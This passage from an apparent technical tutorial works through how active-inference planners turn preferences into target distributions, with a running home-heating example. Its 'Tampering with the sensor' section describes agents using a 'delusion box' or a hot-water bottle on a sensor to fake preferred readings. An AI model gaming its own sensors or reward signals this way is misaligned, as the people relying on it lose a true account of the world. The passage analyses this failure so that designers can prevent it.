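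Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that the necessary predictions are "optimistic". The body keeps expecting adequate glucose throughout a famine, and this expectation drives the search for food. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, answer that nobody can tell which predictions are optimistic without knowing what someone wants. A feast with friends is an optimistic prediction for most people, but an ascetic might hope for a day alone. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* also rejects the label, because an animal that seeks out dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" about sitting in the dark.

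Sun and Firestone's better argument is about pessimistic predictions. Someone who predicts that they will drink too much tonight may bring less cash or ask friends to keep watch. If strong predictions tended to fulfil themselves, we would expect this person to drink more, and the friends, who now share the prediction, to encourage it. Likewise, expecting a stock-market crash doesn't make people try to cause one. These examples show that people can confidently predict an outcome they are trying to avoid, which is ordinary for a planner whose Q differs from its C.

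Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) give a different reply in *Curious Inferences*. An agent that minimises expected free energy over a long period gains from learning about the world, so it will leave the room out of curiosity, even if this raises its prediction error for a while. They say such models make testable predictions, for instance about eye movements, but concede that the approach may not explain poetry reading or rollercoaster riding in detail. Sun and Firestone ask how long the period should be. They also point to people who replay a favourite song, or who take an exciting trip when they are terminally ill and have little use for better predictions.

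If the agent already knows what it will find outside the room, the information gain from leaving is zero, so curiosity gives it no reason to leave and any reason has to come from the target.

### Can one state be both a belief and a desire?

*Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) criticises the account on which a person reaches for a mug by predicting that the hand is already there and giving less weight to the evidence that it isn't. Precision is zero-sum, so more weight on the prediction means less on the evidence. If the hand is at 0 cm, the mug is at 40 cm and the prediction gets 90% of the weight, the combined estimate puts the hand at 36 cm. That may be enough to drive the movement, but it is too inaccurate to steer it well. Reversing the weights gives an estimate of 4 cm, which is nearly right but provides little drive to move. Yet people can watch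 their own reaching and correct it when something disturbs it halfway.

Yon and colleagues also describe people with drug addictions who expect no pleasure from a drug but still feel compelled to take it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may feel strong urges to do things they believe have no effect. These cases are easier to describe with separate beliefs and desires than with a single web of predictions.

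Klein objects that heavily weighted predictions are hard to revise when a person's circumstances change. To cause drinking, the prediction "I drink water when I'm thirsty" must withstand evidence that the person isn't drinking. But a person should stop drinking the water on learning that it is contaminated, or on beginning a fast or a hunger strike. Adding an exception for each case makes the prediction enormously complicated, and it is unclear how an unrevisable prediction could acquire exceptions. If desires are separate from predictions, the person can simply stop wanting the contaminated water.

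Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that precision is flexible. A hunger striker's political expectations temporarily have more precision than expectations about food. When a child who expects to be a "math whiz" does badly, the goal can become an ordinary belief that evidence corrects. This account fits both cases, but something must set the precisions so that the right predictions prevail. Junker and colleagues suspect that desire re-enters the account here.

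Much of the dispute disappears once one looks at how planners in active inference work. Junker and colleagues distinguish two theories that researchers often conflate. In the older one, the model itself contains optimistic expectations, which drive action directly. In the one built on expected free energy, the planner stores its beliefs about observations and transitions in matrices A and B, and its preferred outcomes in a separate matrix C. They imagine an agent that prefers seeing red but has only seen blue. It learns to predict blue everywhere, while C still favours red. Its beliefs therefore differ from its wants, which is why the title calls such minds "Humean", after David Hume's view that beliefs alone do not motivate.

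They add that a "belief" in Bayesian statistics is just a probability distribution. How a system uses the distribution determines whether the system should revise it to fit the world or act to make the world fit it. On this reading, calling C a prior belief is harmless as long as it isn't updated like one. *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* also argues that these models can include desires. To separate a drive for information from a drive for reward, it simulates an agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons.

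Klein (2020), in the unpublished note *Predictive Processing*, also objects that a system receiving only error signals, each carrying little information, needs many rounds of guessing and correction. That is too slow when a lion is approaching. A planner that forecasts the results of its options largely avoids this problem because it can choose before any error arises.

### Learning the target from experience

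The difference between wanting and expecting matters in practice when the planner learns its target. Junker and colleagues discuss a 2021 proposal by Noor Sajid and colleagues in which the planner counts the outcomes it observes and comes to prefer the frequent ones. In the simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to seek out obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare this to a visitor in an Italian village who orders at random, gets spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and then eats it every night for life.

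The same rule would ruin the heating target. Suppose the household starts with a count of one for each reading and then records 40 "cold" and 10 "warm" during a winter with a broken boiler. The learned target is 0.21 for "warm" and 0.79 for "cold". Running the heater on low, which makes "warm" 75% likely, now has a risk of 0.66 nats, while leaving it off, which makes "warm" 30% likely, has a risk of 0.02. The planner would therefore leave the heater off, and the room would be likely to stay cold.

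Experience is a good source for the target only if it comes from a time when things were going well. In a 2009 simulation that Junker and colleagues describe, Friston and colleagues showed an agent the correct solution to a task and then let it act to reproduce what it had seen. The agent's expectations served as goals because the demonstrator had already chosen the goal.

### Two meanings of P(o)

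Even authors who distinguish wanting from expecting can confuse them in an equation if they write P(o) for both. The model's own P(o), called the marginal likelihood, is the probability of an observation averaged over the hidden states. Champion and colleagues point out that this probability changes as the planner gathers observations and revises its beliefs about states, whereas preferences usually stay fixed.

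For the noisy heating sensor, the joint probability of a "cold" reading and a warm room is 0.08, and that of a "cold" reading and a cold room is 0.17, so the marginal likelihood of "cold" is 0.25. Dividing the joint probabilities by 0.25 gives the correct beliefs, 0.32 for a warm room and 0.68 for a cold one. Someone who took P("cold") to be the preference of 0.1 would divide by 0.1 instead and get 0.8 and 1.7, which aren't valid beliefs because they add up to more than 1.

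In a long derivation the same mistake is harder to spot. Champion and colleagues examine a step in a 2019 paper by Parr and Friston, which splits a joint distribution into beliefs about states given observations and a distribution over observations, and then treats the second factor as preferences. If the joint distribution is the model's own, the preferences must equal the marginal likelihood. If it is the target's, the step works only when the target and the model share the same beliefs about states given observations. Suppose they do, and also share the likelihood mapping A. Writing P(s) for the planner's prior over states and C(s) for its preferences, Bayes' rule gives

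A(o|s) P(s) / P(o) = A(o|s) C(s) / C(o).

If an observation o is possible in every state, A(o|s) can be cancelled, which leaves P(s) = C(s) × P(o)/C(o). The ratio P(o)/C(o) is the same for every state, and P(s) and C(s) each sum to one, so the ratio must be 1 and P(s) = C(s). The planner could then prefer only what it already expected, whatever its designer intended.

Champion and colleagues fix this by writing the target as a separate distribution. It can borrow the model's likelihood mapping, because the planner's preferences don't change how its sensor works, but it has its own distribution over states and therefore its own posterior over states given an observation. They say that recent treatments, including the 2022 textbook, no longer make the 2019 mistake. The marginal likelihood and the target could still coincide for a system that has settled into a steady state, if the theory defines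 the target as that steady state, but a planner still working towards a goal has not settled into one.

### Risk over states and risk over observations

With a shared likelihood mapping, one can compare preferences over states with preferences over observations. The target over states, C(s), determines a target over observations:

C(o) = Σ A(o|s) C(s), summing over the states s.

The joint forecast is A(o|s)Q(s) and the joint target is A(o|s)C(s). Their ratio is Q(s)/C(s), because A cancels, so the KL divergence between the joint distributions equals the risk over states. Splitting the same divergence with the observation first, as Hafner and colleagues do, gives

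KL(Q(s)||C(s)) = KL(Q(o)||C(o)) + the average under Q(o) of KL(Q(s|o)||C(s|o)).

The last term is an average of KL divergences, so it cannot be negative, and the risk over states is at least as large as the risk over observations. Both versions of expected free energy add the same ambiguity term, so the version that uses risk over states is an upper bound on the version that uses risk over observations. The gap is the average KL divergence between the planner's beliefs about the state after an observation and the target's distribution over states given the same observation.

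For the noisy heating sensor, suppose the household wants the room to be warm with probability 0.9. The implied target for a "warm" reading is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.825. The low-heat plan makes the room warm with probability 0.8 and the reading "warm" with probability 0.75. Its risk is 0.044 nats over states and 0.018 over observations, a difference of 0.027 before rounding. Adding the ambiguity of 0.345 gives totals of 0.389 for states and 0.362 for observations.

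Champion and colleagues find that each version has a theoretical weakness. The 2022 textbook derives the version over states from the assumption that the agent will reach its preferred distribution, but this version does not equal the information-gain form of expected free energy. The version over observations does, but it lacks its own justification. The justification for the version over states does not automatically carry over, because that version is only an upper bound on the version over observations.

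### Which targets the sensor allows

Going from preferences over states to preferences over observations always works. The reverse can fail, as Champion and colleagues show with two states and two observations. The first observation appears 60% of the time in the first state and 40% of the time in the second, so the columns of A are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). The designer wants the observations in proportions (0.8, 0.2). If x is the preferred probability of the first state, then

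0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.8,

which gives x = 2. The second state must then have a probability of −1. The preferences over states would be (2, −1), which add up to one but are not a distribution, and rescaling cannot help because A is invertible and no other solution exists.

A target of 80% for the first observation would require a better sensor, because even a planner that is certain to be in the first state gets that observation only 60% of the time. The achievable targets for the first observation run from 40% to 60%. In general, the achievable targets are all the weighted averages of the columns of A, with non-negative weights that add up to one. With three observations and three states, they usually form a triangle inside the larger triangle of all distributions.

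The heating target of 0.9 for a "warm" reading is a borderline case. The noisy sensor reads "warm" 90% of the time in a warm room, so only a preference for certain warmth, (1, 0), implies that target. This preference gives a cold room zero probability, so any plan that might leave the room cold has infinite risk over states, even though the low-heat plan's risk over observations is only 0.092. A designer who copied 0.9 between the observation and state versions without converting it would get a quite different goal.

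When A is a permutation matrix, each state produces one observation with certainty, and no two states produce the same one. Any observation target is then possible, the two versions of risk are equal, and ambiguity is zero. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* identifies a similar condition, almost no random fluctuation, under which the different forms of expected free energy agree. Most problems that call for a planner with hidden states do not meet it.

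Champion and colleagues note that this result affects derivations that need both kinds of preference at once, and would cause trouble for a planner that used both together. A planner that uses only preferences over observations, or only preferences over states, works without difficulty. In their example, a target of (0.8, 0.2) still gives every plan a finite risk over observations. The best plan makes the first state certain and has a risk of 0.105, so the risk never reaches zero. With an unreachable target of this kind, the planner makes the first observation as likely as possible.

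### Tampering with the sensor

Preferences over observations are often easier to write down than preferences over states. Champion and colleagues note that specifying which states are good requires a full model, which the planner may first have to learn. In deep active inference, where neural networks learn the states from data, one number in the learned representation may mix several features of the world, and nobody may know which values correspond to a warm room. The household can still specify its preferred sensor readings on the first day.

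But a planner with preferences over readings only has to produce the right readings. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its inputs before receiving them. They argued that an agent seeking reward would use the box to give itself reward signals, and an agent seeking accurate predictions would use it to make its inputs easy to predict, as in the dark room problem. Only their knowledge-seeking agent would have no reason to do this, because inputs it wrote itself would teach it nothing about the world.

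A hot-water bottle can serve as a delusion box for the heating planner. Suppose the sensor is accurate unless a hot-water bottle is touching it, in which case it always reads "warm". The planner can either run the heater on low, or leave the room cold and put the bottle on the sensor, where it stays 90% of the time.

| State | Reading | Target | Heater on low | Bottle on sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
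| Warm room | warm | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Cold room, bottle absent or fallen | cold | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Cold room, bottle in place | warm | 0.01 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Risk over observations | | | 0.092 | 0 |
| Risk over states | | | 0.101 | 4.05 |

A planner that scores readings will choose the bottle because it matches the preferred readings perfectly, while a planner that scores states will run the heater. Ambiguity is zero under both plans, because each state always gives the same reading. Deriving the target of 0.9 for "warm" readings from sensible preferences over states does not stop the first planner from choosing the bottle, because the conversion discards the distinction between a warm room and a warm sensor.

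Champion and colleagues leave open whether minimising the two scores ever leads to different behaviour, and in this example it does. They write that minimising the upper bound will also minimise the risk over observations, but running the heater has the smaller bound and the higher risk over observations. A small upper bound guarantees that the risk beneath it is small, but a plan with a larger bound may have a smaller risk still.

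Preferences over states prevent tampering only if the planner's model includes tampering. Suppose the model has just two states, "warm room" and "cold room", and the planner learns from experience that "warm" readings follow when it uses the bottle. It may conclude that the bottle warms the room. It would then predict a warm room with probability 0.9, and the bottle would again get a nearly perfect score, even with a target over states. The household could add a second thermometer across the room and define the target over pairs of readings, giving very little probability to pairs that disagree. Using the bottle would then be a bad plan even if the model had no state for tampering, though a planner with two bottles could still make both thermometers read "warm".

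## Putting numbers on the target distribution

After a household decides whether its target distribution describes sensor readings or the actual state of the rooms, it still has to assign each outcome a probability. It could choose numbers such as 0.9 and 0.1 directly, but people usually find it easier to say how much better one outcome is than another. Most designers therefore start with utilities and convert them into probabilities.

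### From utilities to probabilities

The designer gives each outcome o a utility u(o), picks a positive number β, the inverse temperature, and sets

C(o) = exp(β × u(o)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(β × u) over all outcomes.

Suppose "warm" has a utility of 1, "cold" has a utility of 0, and β is ln 9, about 2.20. Exponentiating β times each utility gives 9 and 1, and dividing by their total gives target probabilities of 0.9 for "warm" and 0.1 for "cold". A larger β gives a sharper target, and a β of zero makes all outcomes equally probable.

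This formula, the softmax function, is common in active inference. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* uses it to turn a player's returns into prior beliefs about outcomes. Shah and Pashea (2026), in *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, apply it to a trust game in which a player with 10 units can invest up to 5 with a partner. The player's payoff depends on the investment and on whether the partner cooperates, and has eleven possible values from 5 to 12.5. Shah and Pashea divide the payoffs by a temperature τ, which is 1/β. If τ were 1, the best payoff would be about 1,800 times as probable as the worst, but if τ were 5, it would be only 4.5 times as probable.

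*An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (2010) explains the exponential with the example of a breakfast. The utility of coffee and a croissant should equal, up to a constant, the utility of the coffee plus the utility of the croissant for someone who already has the coffee. The probabilities of the same events multiply. If utility depends only on probability, and more probable events have higher utility, then utility must be a positive multiple of the logarithm of probability, plus a constant. Solving for probability gives the exponential formula.

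The argument determines the form of the formula but not the value of β, so the designer has to find β some other way. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011), the logarithm is multiplied by a "conversion factor" between utility and information, and any positive factor satisfies the axioms.

Only differences in utility affect the target. Adding 5 to every utility multiplies every exponential by the same amount, which cancels when the designer divides by Z. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Active inference* with a game on a 3×3 frozen lake, where a Frisbee lies in one of two squares and a hole in the other. They gave the Frisbee +4 nats and the hole −4, so the Frisbee was e⁸, or about 3,000, times as probable as the hole under the target. In another test, they gave the hole a negative value and left everything else at zero. The agent then avoided both squares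 and wandered until its 15 moves ran out, because the Frisbee had the same utility as bare ice and was not worth the risk of falling into the hole.

### The scale of the utilities

The unit of utility is arbitrary in expected utility theory, so a household can score "warm" as 1 or as 2 without changing its choices. But in the exponential formula, doubling the utilities squares the odds. The table shows the risk, in nats, of three heater settings when the household halves or doubles its original utilities and keeps β at ln 9.

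| Utility of "warm" | Target for "warm" | Low (75% warm) | Medium (90% warm) | High (99% warm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.072 | 0.243 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.092 | 0 | 0.071 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.549 | 0.127 | 0.0002 |

Each utility scale leads to a different setting, although maximizing expected utility would lead to "high" at every scale. Multiplying β by a factor has the same effect as multiplying the utilities by that factor, so neither β nor the utility scale can be interpreted without the other.

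The problem is easy to overlook when the utilities come from somewhere else. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) describes systems that use the rewards of an existing reinforcement learning task as the log target, which amounts to setting β to 1. If the task gives 100 points for success and none for failure, success becomes e¹⁰⁰ times as probable as failure under the target, simply because of the scale chosen for the rewards. Sajid and colleagues avoided this in their comparison with reinforcement learning by translating a reward of −100 into a log preference of −ln 5, or −1.6 nats.

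β also sets the price of information. Expected free energy adds information gain, in nats, to β times the expected utility, so one nat of information is worth 1/β units of utility. At β = ln 9, the household's planner would give up 4.6 percentage points of probability on "warm" to gain a tenth of a nat. If the household doubled its utilities, the planner would give up only 2.3 points. In the frozen lake, finding out which of two equally likely squares holds the Frisbee is worth at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. With 8 nats between the Frisbee and the hole, moving 9 percentage points of probability from the hole to the Frisbee is worth slightly more than that.

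When there are several observation variables, the designer has to choose a scale for each one. *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) sets separate preferences for a structure's vibration and for the stiffness of its columns and beams, and notes that the relative sizes of these preferences determine how much each affects the choice of action. If the household also had a target for its electricity bill, the scales for temperature and the bill would determine how cold the room could get before the planner spent more money.

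If the planner scores plans only by the expected log target, the scale of that score doesn't affect which plan scores highest, because the score is an ordinary expected utility. *JAXbounce* (Kaul, Klar and colleagues, 2026) uses a bat-and-ball game in which the target is a Gaussian centred on a collision signal of 1. It describes the variance as the "tightness" of the preference and multiplies the score by a further factor of 5. In the version without information gain, the agent picks the plan with the highest score, which is always the one with the smallest average squared distance from 1, whatever the variance and multiplier. Both numbers can affect the choice when the score includes information gain.

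A designer can choose β by deciding how much a nat of information should be worth, as in the trade-off between information and warmth. Asking the household how often it wants the room to be warm is less useful, because it will probably say "always", which no finite β can produce.

### Splitting an outcome in two

The target also depends on how finely the designer divides the outcomes, even if the household's preferences stay the same. Suppose a new sensor replaces "cold" with two readings, "chilly" and "freezing", which the household dislikes equally. Both have a utility of 0, so the exponentials are now 9, 1 and 1, and the target for "warm" falls from 0.9 to 9/11, or about 0.82. With ten equally bad cold readings, it would fall to 9/19, or about 0.47.

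This can reverse a choice. With two possible readings, the medium setting matched the target exactly and the low setting scored 0.092. Now suppose there are three, with each setting's cold readings split evenly between "chilly" and "freezing". The low setting now scores 0.014 and the medium setting 0.026, so the planner chooses low. Expected utility would still favor medium, at 0.9 against 0.75 for low.

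The breakfast argument avoids this by attaching utilities to events, which can contain several outcomes. If "cold" has a utility of 0 and its two halves, "chilly" and "freezing", are equally probable, each half must have a utility of −(ln 2)/β, or −0.315. The target is then 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, as it should be. But this is an odd way to describe what anyone wants. The household would have to dislike both "chilly" and "freezing" more than "cold", even though every cold reading is one or the other. The same rule gives the event "warm or cold" a higher utility than "warm", because it is more probable, although most people would rather be sure of a warm room than be told it will be either warm or cold.

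It is simpler to keep the utilities and add a base weight m(o) to each outcome:

C(o) is proportional to m(o) × exp(β × u(o)).

Giving "chilly" and "freezing" a weight of one half each restores the target of 0.9 for "warm". In KL control, the default distribution p0 provides these weights. A designer without a natural default can first choose a probability for each broad category and then divide it among the readings in that category.

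Base weights do not remove every effect of the split. If the cold readings under the low setting are always "chilly", the planner adds a penalty of 0.25 × ln 2, or 0.173 nats, because the target divides them evenly. The household does not care how they are divided, and that indifference needs a different treatment.

For continuous outcomes, choosing the base weight means choosing a scale on which equal intervals count equally. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the target probabilities unchanged because it stretches every interval by the same factor, but a change that stretches some intervals more than others can alter them. Suppose a room takes between 10 and 60 minutes to warm up, and the household gives a utility of 1 to anything under 20 minutes and 0 to anything longer, with β still at ln 9. If equal numbers of minutes count equally, the target gives a probability of 0.69 to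 warming up within 20 minutes. If the engineer instead records speed, defined as one divided by the time, and counts equal ranges of speed equally, the probability is 0.93.

Properly converting a target density from minutes to speeds leaves every divergence unchanged, but applying the exponential formula afresh on each scale can change the divergences. A specification should therefore state the base weight, for instance "uniform in minutes between 10 and 60", as well as the utilities.

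When a rule assigns preferences by category number, changing the number of categories can also change the scale of the preferences. In the target for one of the mechanical systems, the log preference of the i-th vibration level is i − 1, so each level is e times as probable as the one below. With five levels, the gap between the calmest and the strongest vibration would be 4 nats. With the same range divided into ten levels, it would be 9 nats.

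### Forbidden outcomes

The exponential of a finite utility is never zero, so an outcome has zero probability in the target only if the designer sets that probability to zero directly or gives the outcome a utility of minus infinity. *A conversion between utility and information* (2009) assumes finite rewards in its corresponding result, and this assumption excludes zero probabilities.

If the target distribution forbids a burst pipe by giving it a probability of zero, any plan that leaves some chance of one scores infinity. In a hard frost, that may be every plan. The same thing happens with a learned model that starts with a count of one for each outcome, because it never forecasts a probability of exactly zero, even for something physically impossible.

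The common remedy is to replace the zero with a small positive probability ε, called a floor. Numerical software sometimes adds a floor automatically, such as 10⁻¹⁶, before taking a logarithm, so a designer who writes a zero may get a floor they didn't choose. With a floor of ε, a small forecast probability q of the forbidden outcome adds about q × ln(q/ε) − q to the score.

A floor discourages a bad outcome much less than its small value suggests. Suppose the target gives a burst pipe a probability of one in a million and otherwise keeps "warm" and "cold" at nine to one. The low setting never bursts a pipe and scores 0.092. Another plan matches the nine-to-one ratio exactly but sometimes bursts a pipe. The planner will prefer the second plan as long as the chance of a burst is below about 1.1%, which is 11,000 times the probability in the target.

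Lowering the floor raises the penalty only slowly, because the penalty depends on the floor's logarithm. With a floor of one in a trillion, the planner would still accept a 0.44% chance, and with a floor of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ it would accept 0.04%. For a one-in-a-thousand chance of a burst pipe to carry a penalty of one nat, the floor would have to be about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁸. An ordinary floating-point number cannot hold a value that small, so the program would have to store the logarithm of the target instead.

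It is better to decide how large a penalty a given chance of the outcome should carry, and calculate ε from that, than to pick a number that looks negligible. If some probability of the outcome is unacceptable whatever a plan's other benefits, a separate limit on the probability expresses this more directly. If no plan is within the limit, the planner can choose the one with the lowest chance of a burst pipe, so it can still rank the plans, which it could not do with a zero in the target.

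### Having no preference

Giving all values of a variable the same utility expresses indifference in expected utility theory, because the variable then adds the same constant to every plan's expected utility. But the exponential formula turns equal utilities into a uniform target, and the KL divergence penalises any plan that makes one value more probable than another.

Suppose the house has two identical radiators and a display that shows which one is on. Nobody cares which, so the designer gives "left" and "right" a target probability of one half each. One plan always uses the left radiator and makes the room warm 90% of the time. Another uses a faulty timer that picks a radiator at random and makes the room warm half the time, whichever radiator it picks.

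| Plan | Risk from warmth | Risk from the radiator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left radiator | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Faulty timer | 0.511 | 0 | 0.511 |

The planner uses the faulty timer because it alternates between the radiators, something the household never asked for.

With a uniform target over n observations, the risk is ln n minus the entropy of the forecast. The full expected free energy adds the ambiguity, which gives ln n minus the information gain, so variation in the observations improves a plan's score only if it reveals something about the hidden state. Random flickering on a display doesn't improve the score, but the radiator display shows exactly which radiator is on, so all its variation counts as information and the faulty timer keeps its advantage.

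Shah and Pashea use a flat vector of two zeros to express no direct preference about whether a partner cooperates. This suits their purpose because their agent has a reason to learn what kind of partner it has. Sajid and colleagues removed all preferences from an agent on the frozen lake. That agent learned as much about the lake from falling into the hole as from finding the Frisbee. It reached the Frisbee about half the time and scored 50 on average, compared with 99.9 for the agent with preferences.

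The designer can remove a variable from the score by leaving it out of both the predicted and the preferred distributions. Kaul and colleagues do this in their bat-and-ball game, where the state-based agent observes the positions of the ball and bat and the collision signal but has a preference only about the signal. The method in *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (Champion, Grześ and Bowman, 2022) is more flexible. It divides the observations into groups, gives each group its own target and adds up the risks. In the paper's test, an agent moves shapes around an image and prefers different positions for different shapes, so shape and position have to share a group. A target for that group needs at most 3,168 numbers, compared with 760,320 for every combination of the five variables. But a group with a uniform target still rewards spread-out predictions, so a variable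 the designer has no preference about should not have a group.

A designer can get the same result by setting the target for the variable equal to the forecast. Let x be the reading and y the radiator. If the target for the pair is C(x)Q(y|x), the ratio of forecast to target is

Q(x)Q(y|x) / ( C(x)Q(y|x) ) = Q(x)/C(x),

and the radiator has dropped out. The "leave-to-the-fate" option in fully probabilistic design does the same for the planner's actions, and a designer can treat part of the ideal environment model in the same way.

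The forecast in this formula has to be Q(y|x), the probability of the radiator given the reading. Using the overall probability Q(y) instead adds a penalty whenever the two variables are related. Suppose a lamp lights up whenever the reading is "cold", and we have no preference about the lamp. The low heater setting scores 0.092 with Q(y|x), as before, but 0.655 with Q(y), because the target then makes the lamp and the reading independent. The medium setting scores 0.325 instead of 0, so it ranks below a plan that is certain to keep the room warm, which scores 0.105.

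### Hard, soft and intermediate goals

Experiments that change only the target are rare. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, trained four kinds of agent to cross a 3×3 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. Some had a hard goal, with nearly all the target probability on one square. Others had a soft goal, which spread the probability according to each square's distance from the goal. Half the agents had the same target at every step, and the other half had a series of intermediate goals, with a different target for each step.

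The agents always knew which square they were on but had to learn what their actions did. There were 10 agents of each kind, and each played 200 episodes of five steps. An agent considered all 256 sequences of four moves, only six of which lead to the goal.

| Target | Success in reaching the goal |
|---|---|
| Hard, with intermediate goals | All 10 agents in every episode from the 8th onwards |
| Soft, with intermediate goals | Slower to learn, and below 100% in several later episodes |
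| Hard or soft, without intermediate goals | A sharp drop around episode 50, then at least 60% of agents in most episodes |

Torresan and colleagues report that, without intermediate goals, agents with soft targets reached the goal 15% of the time, against 14.2% for agents with hard targets. These figures seem to be percentages of time steps, not episodes. If so, the maximum is 20%, because even the shortest route reaches the goal only on the last of the five steps. With ten agents of each kind in one small maze, a difference of 0.8 points is weak evidence about which target is better.

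The agents with intermediate goals succeeded, but they settled on one route and learned less about the effects of their actions elsewhere. The agents without intermediate goals eventually found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if something blocked a route, though they did not test this. Intermediate goals also require a designer who already knows a good route.

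The most useful finding is that the agents without intermediate goals often gave better scores to unfamiliar plans that missed the goal than to plans they knew would reach it. For example, suppose the hard target gives the goal square a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. A familiar plan reaches the goal on its fourth step, and the agent can predict every square along the way with certainty. Each of the first three steps adds a divergence of ln 100, or 4.61 nats, and the fourth adds 0.08, for a total of 13.9. An unfamiliar plan, for which the agent considers all nine squares equally likely at each step, scores better because it adds only 1.91 nats a step, or 7.6 in total.

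The agent therefore prefers the unfamiliar plan, which leaves it uncertain where it will be, to the familiar one, which it knows will put it on the way to the goal. If it had used only the expected log target, the unfamiliar plan would have had a penalty of 16.4 and the agent would have chosen the familiar one.

Intermediate hard goals solve this problem because the correct route matches the target at every step. Intermediate soft goals do not, because each move on the grid has a definite result and no plan can produce the spread-out distribution the target describes. Torresan and colleagues found that, for agents with these soft goals, the risk of every plan settled between 2 and 4 nats, with no clear gap between plans that succeeded and plans that failed. The agents still reached the goal most of the time because they added up the probabilities of all the plans that began with each action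 and took the action with the highest total, instead of following the best-scoring plan. The six successful plans together could therefore outweigh a misleading one.

### Learning the numbers

Mazzaglia and colleagues write that how to define an artificial agent's preferences is still unresolved for many practical applications. One response is to learn them. Kungurtsev and Russo note that the ideal distribution in fully probabilistic design can likewise come from data, or it can come from first principles.

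A target learned by counting the agent's own outcomes, like the one that led an agent to seek out obstacles, depends heavily on what happens to the agent early on. On the frozen lake, some of Sajid and colleagues' agents happened to fall into the hole first, came to prefer it and kept going back. Others came to prefer the Frisbee in the same way. When the agents also had to learn about the lake, they explored it at first, but after five episodes they went straight to the hole.

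Sajid and colleagues count a hole-seeking agent as a success because it behaves consistently, but for a designer with a task in mind it is a failure, and more data from the same agent will not correct it. Suppose there are only two outcomes and the agent always produces each with the probability its current target gives it. Adding each result to the counts is then the same as drawing a ball from an urn and returning it with another of the same colour, a process known as Pólya's urn. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the proportions eventually settle, but every final proportion from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so the learned target would be random.

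Learning the target from someone who already performs the task well is more promising. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) used 5,000 pairs of successive observations from expert players of simple control games. A neural network was trained on these pairs to predict which observation an expert is likely to see next from the current one, and this prediction becomes the target. Learning the target this way does not require a record of the expert's actions.

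Such a target changes with the situation, which matters in the game MountainCar. The car's engine is too weak to climb a hill directly, so the car has to reverse away from the goal first to gain speed. A fixed target centred on the goal penalises reversing. Shin and colleagues found that agents with the fixed target learned very little in MountainCar, while agents with the expert target learned to reach the goal. In CartPole, where the player balances a pole on a cart, the fixed target only slowed learning. They did not try a fixed target in a third game, Acrobot, because it was unclear what the target should be.

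The expert target also did better than maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an established method for inferring rewards from behaviour, in both MountainCar and CartPole. Directly copying the expert's actions worked about as well in MountainCar and better in CartPole. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only fairly simple games and that the divergence term made learning unstable.

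An expert's record shows what happened, which is not always what the expert wanted. If a householder kept a room warm 90% of the time because the boiler failed on the other days, a planner that copies those frequencies will treat the failures as part of the goal. The network also has to extrapolate a target for situations the expert never encountered. A designer can correct the first problem by using the expert's frequencies as base weights and multiplying them by exp(β × u), where u is the utility of each outcome. With a utility of 1 for "warm" and 0 otherwise, and β at ln 9, the odds for "warm" rise from 9 to 81, and its target probability rises from 0.9 to 0.988.

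## Scoring a one-step plan and comparing the score with expected utility

Once the target is fixed, scoring a one-step plan requires only its forecast. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the KL divergence splits into two sums:

KL(Q||C) = Σ Q(o) ln Q(o) − Σ Q(o) ln C(o).

The first sum is minus the entropy of the forecast and the second is the expected log target, so

risk = −(expected log target) − H(Q).

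Minimising risk therefore means maximising an expected utility plus an entropy. If the designer made the target from utilities with the exponential formula, then ln C(o) = βu(o) − ln Z, and the same equation becomes

risk = −β E[u] − H(Q) + ln Z,

where E[u] is the plan's expected utility. The last term is the same for every plan. A planner that maximises expected utility looks only at the first term, so any disagreement between the two comes from the entropy.

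### The heating plans under both scores

Here are six plans for the room with the perfect sensor and the target of 0.9 for "warm" and 0.1 for "cold". All values are in nats.

| Probability of "warm" | Expected log target | Entropy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | −0.127 | 0.056 | 0.071 |
| 0.90 | −0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.655 | 0.562 | 0.092 |
| 0.30 | −1.643 | 0.611 | 1.033 |
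| 0 | −2.303 | 0 | 2.303 |

The expected log target ranks the plans from most to least likely to warm the room. Risk ranks the 90% plan first, then 99%, then 75%, and then certain warmth. Any plan that warms the room with a probability between about 73.8% and 100% has a lower risk than one that is certain to warm it.

Each extra percentage point of probability on "warm" adds 0.01 × ln 9, or 0.022, to the expected log target, whatever the plan's current probability. It also changes the entropy, by an amount that depends on the current odds. At 75%, an extra point lowers entropy by 0.011 nats, so the score improves. At 90%, it lowers entropy by 0.022 and the two effects cancel. At 99%, entropy falls at a rate of 0.046 per point, which outweighs the gain, and the rate grows without limit as the plan approaches certainty. Adding a little doubt to a certain plan therefore always improves the score,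 unless the target itself is certain.

With two outcomes, the scores can rank plans differently only when at least one plan raises the chance of warmth above the 90% target. Up to 90%, raising that chance improves both scores, so they rank plans the same way for a household whose heater is too weak to exceed the target.

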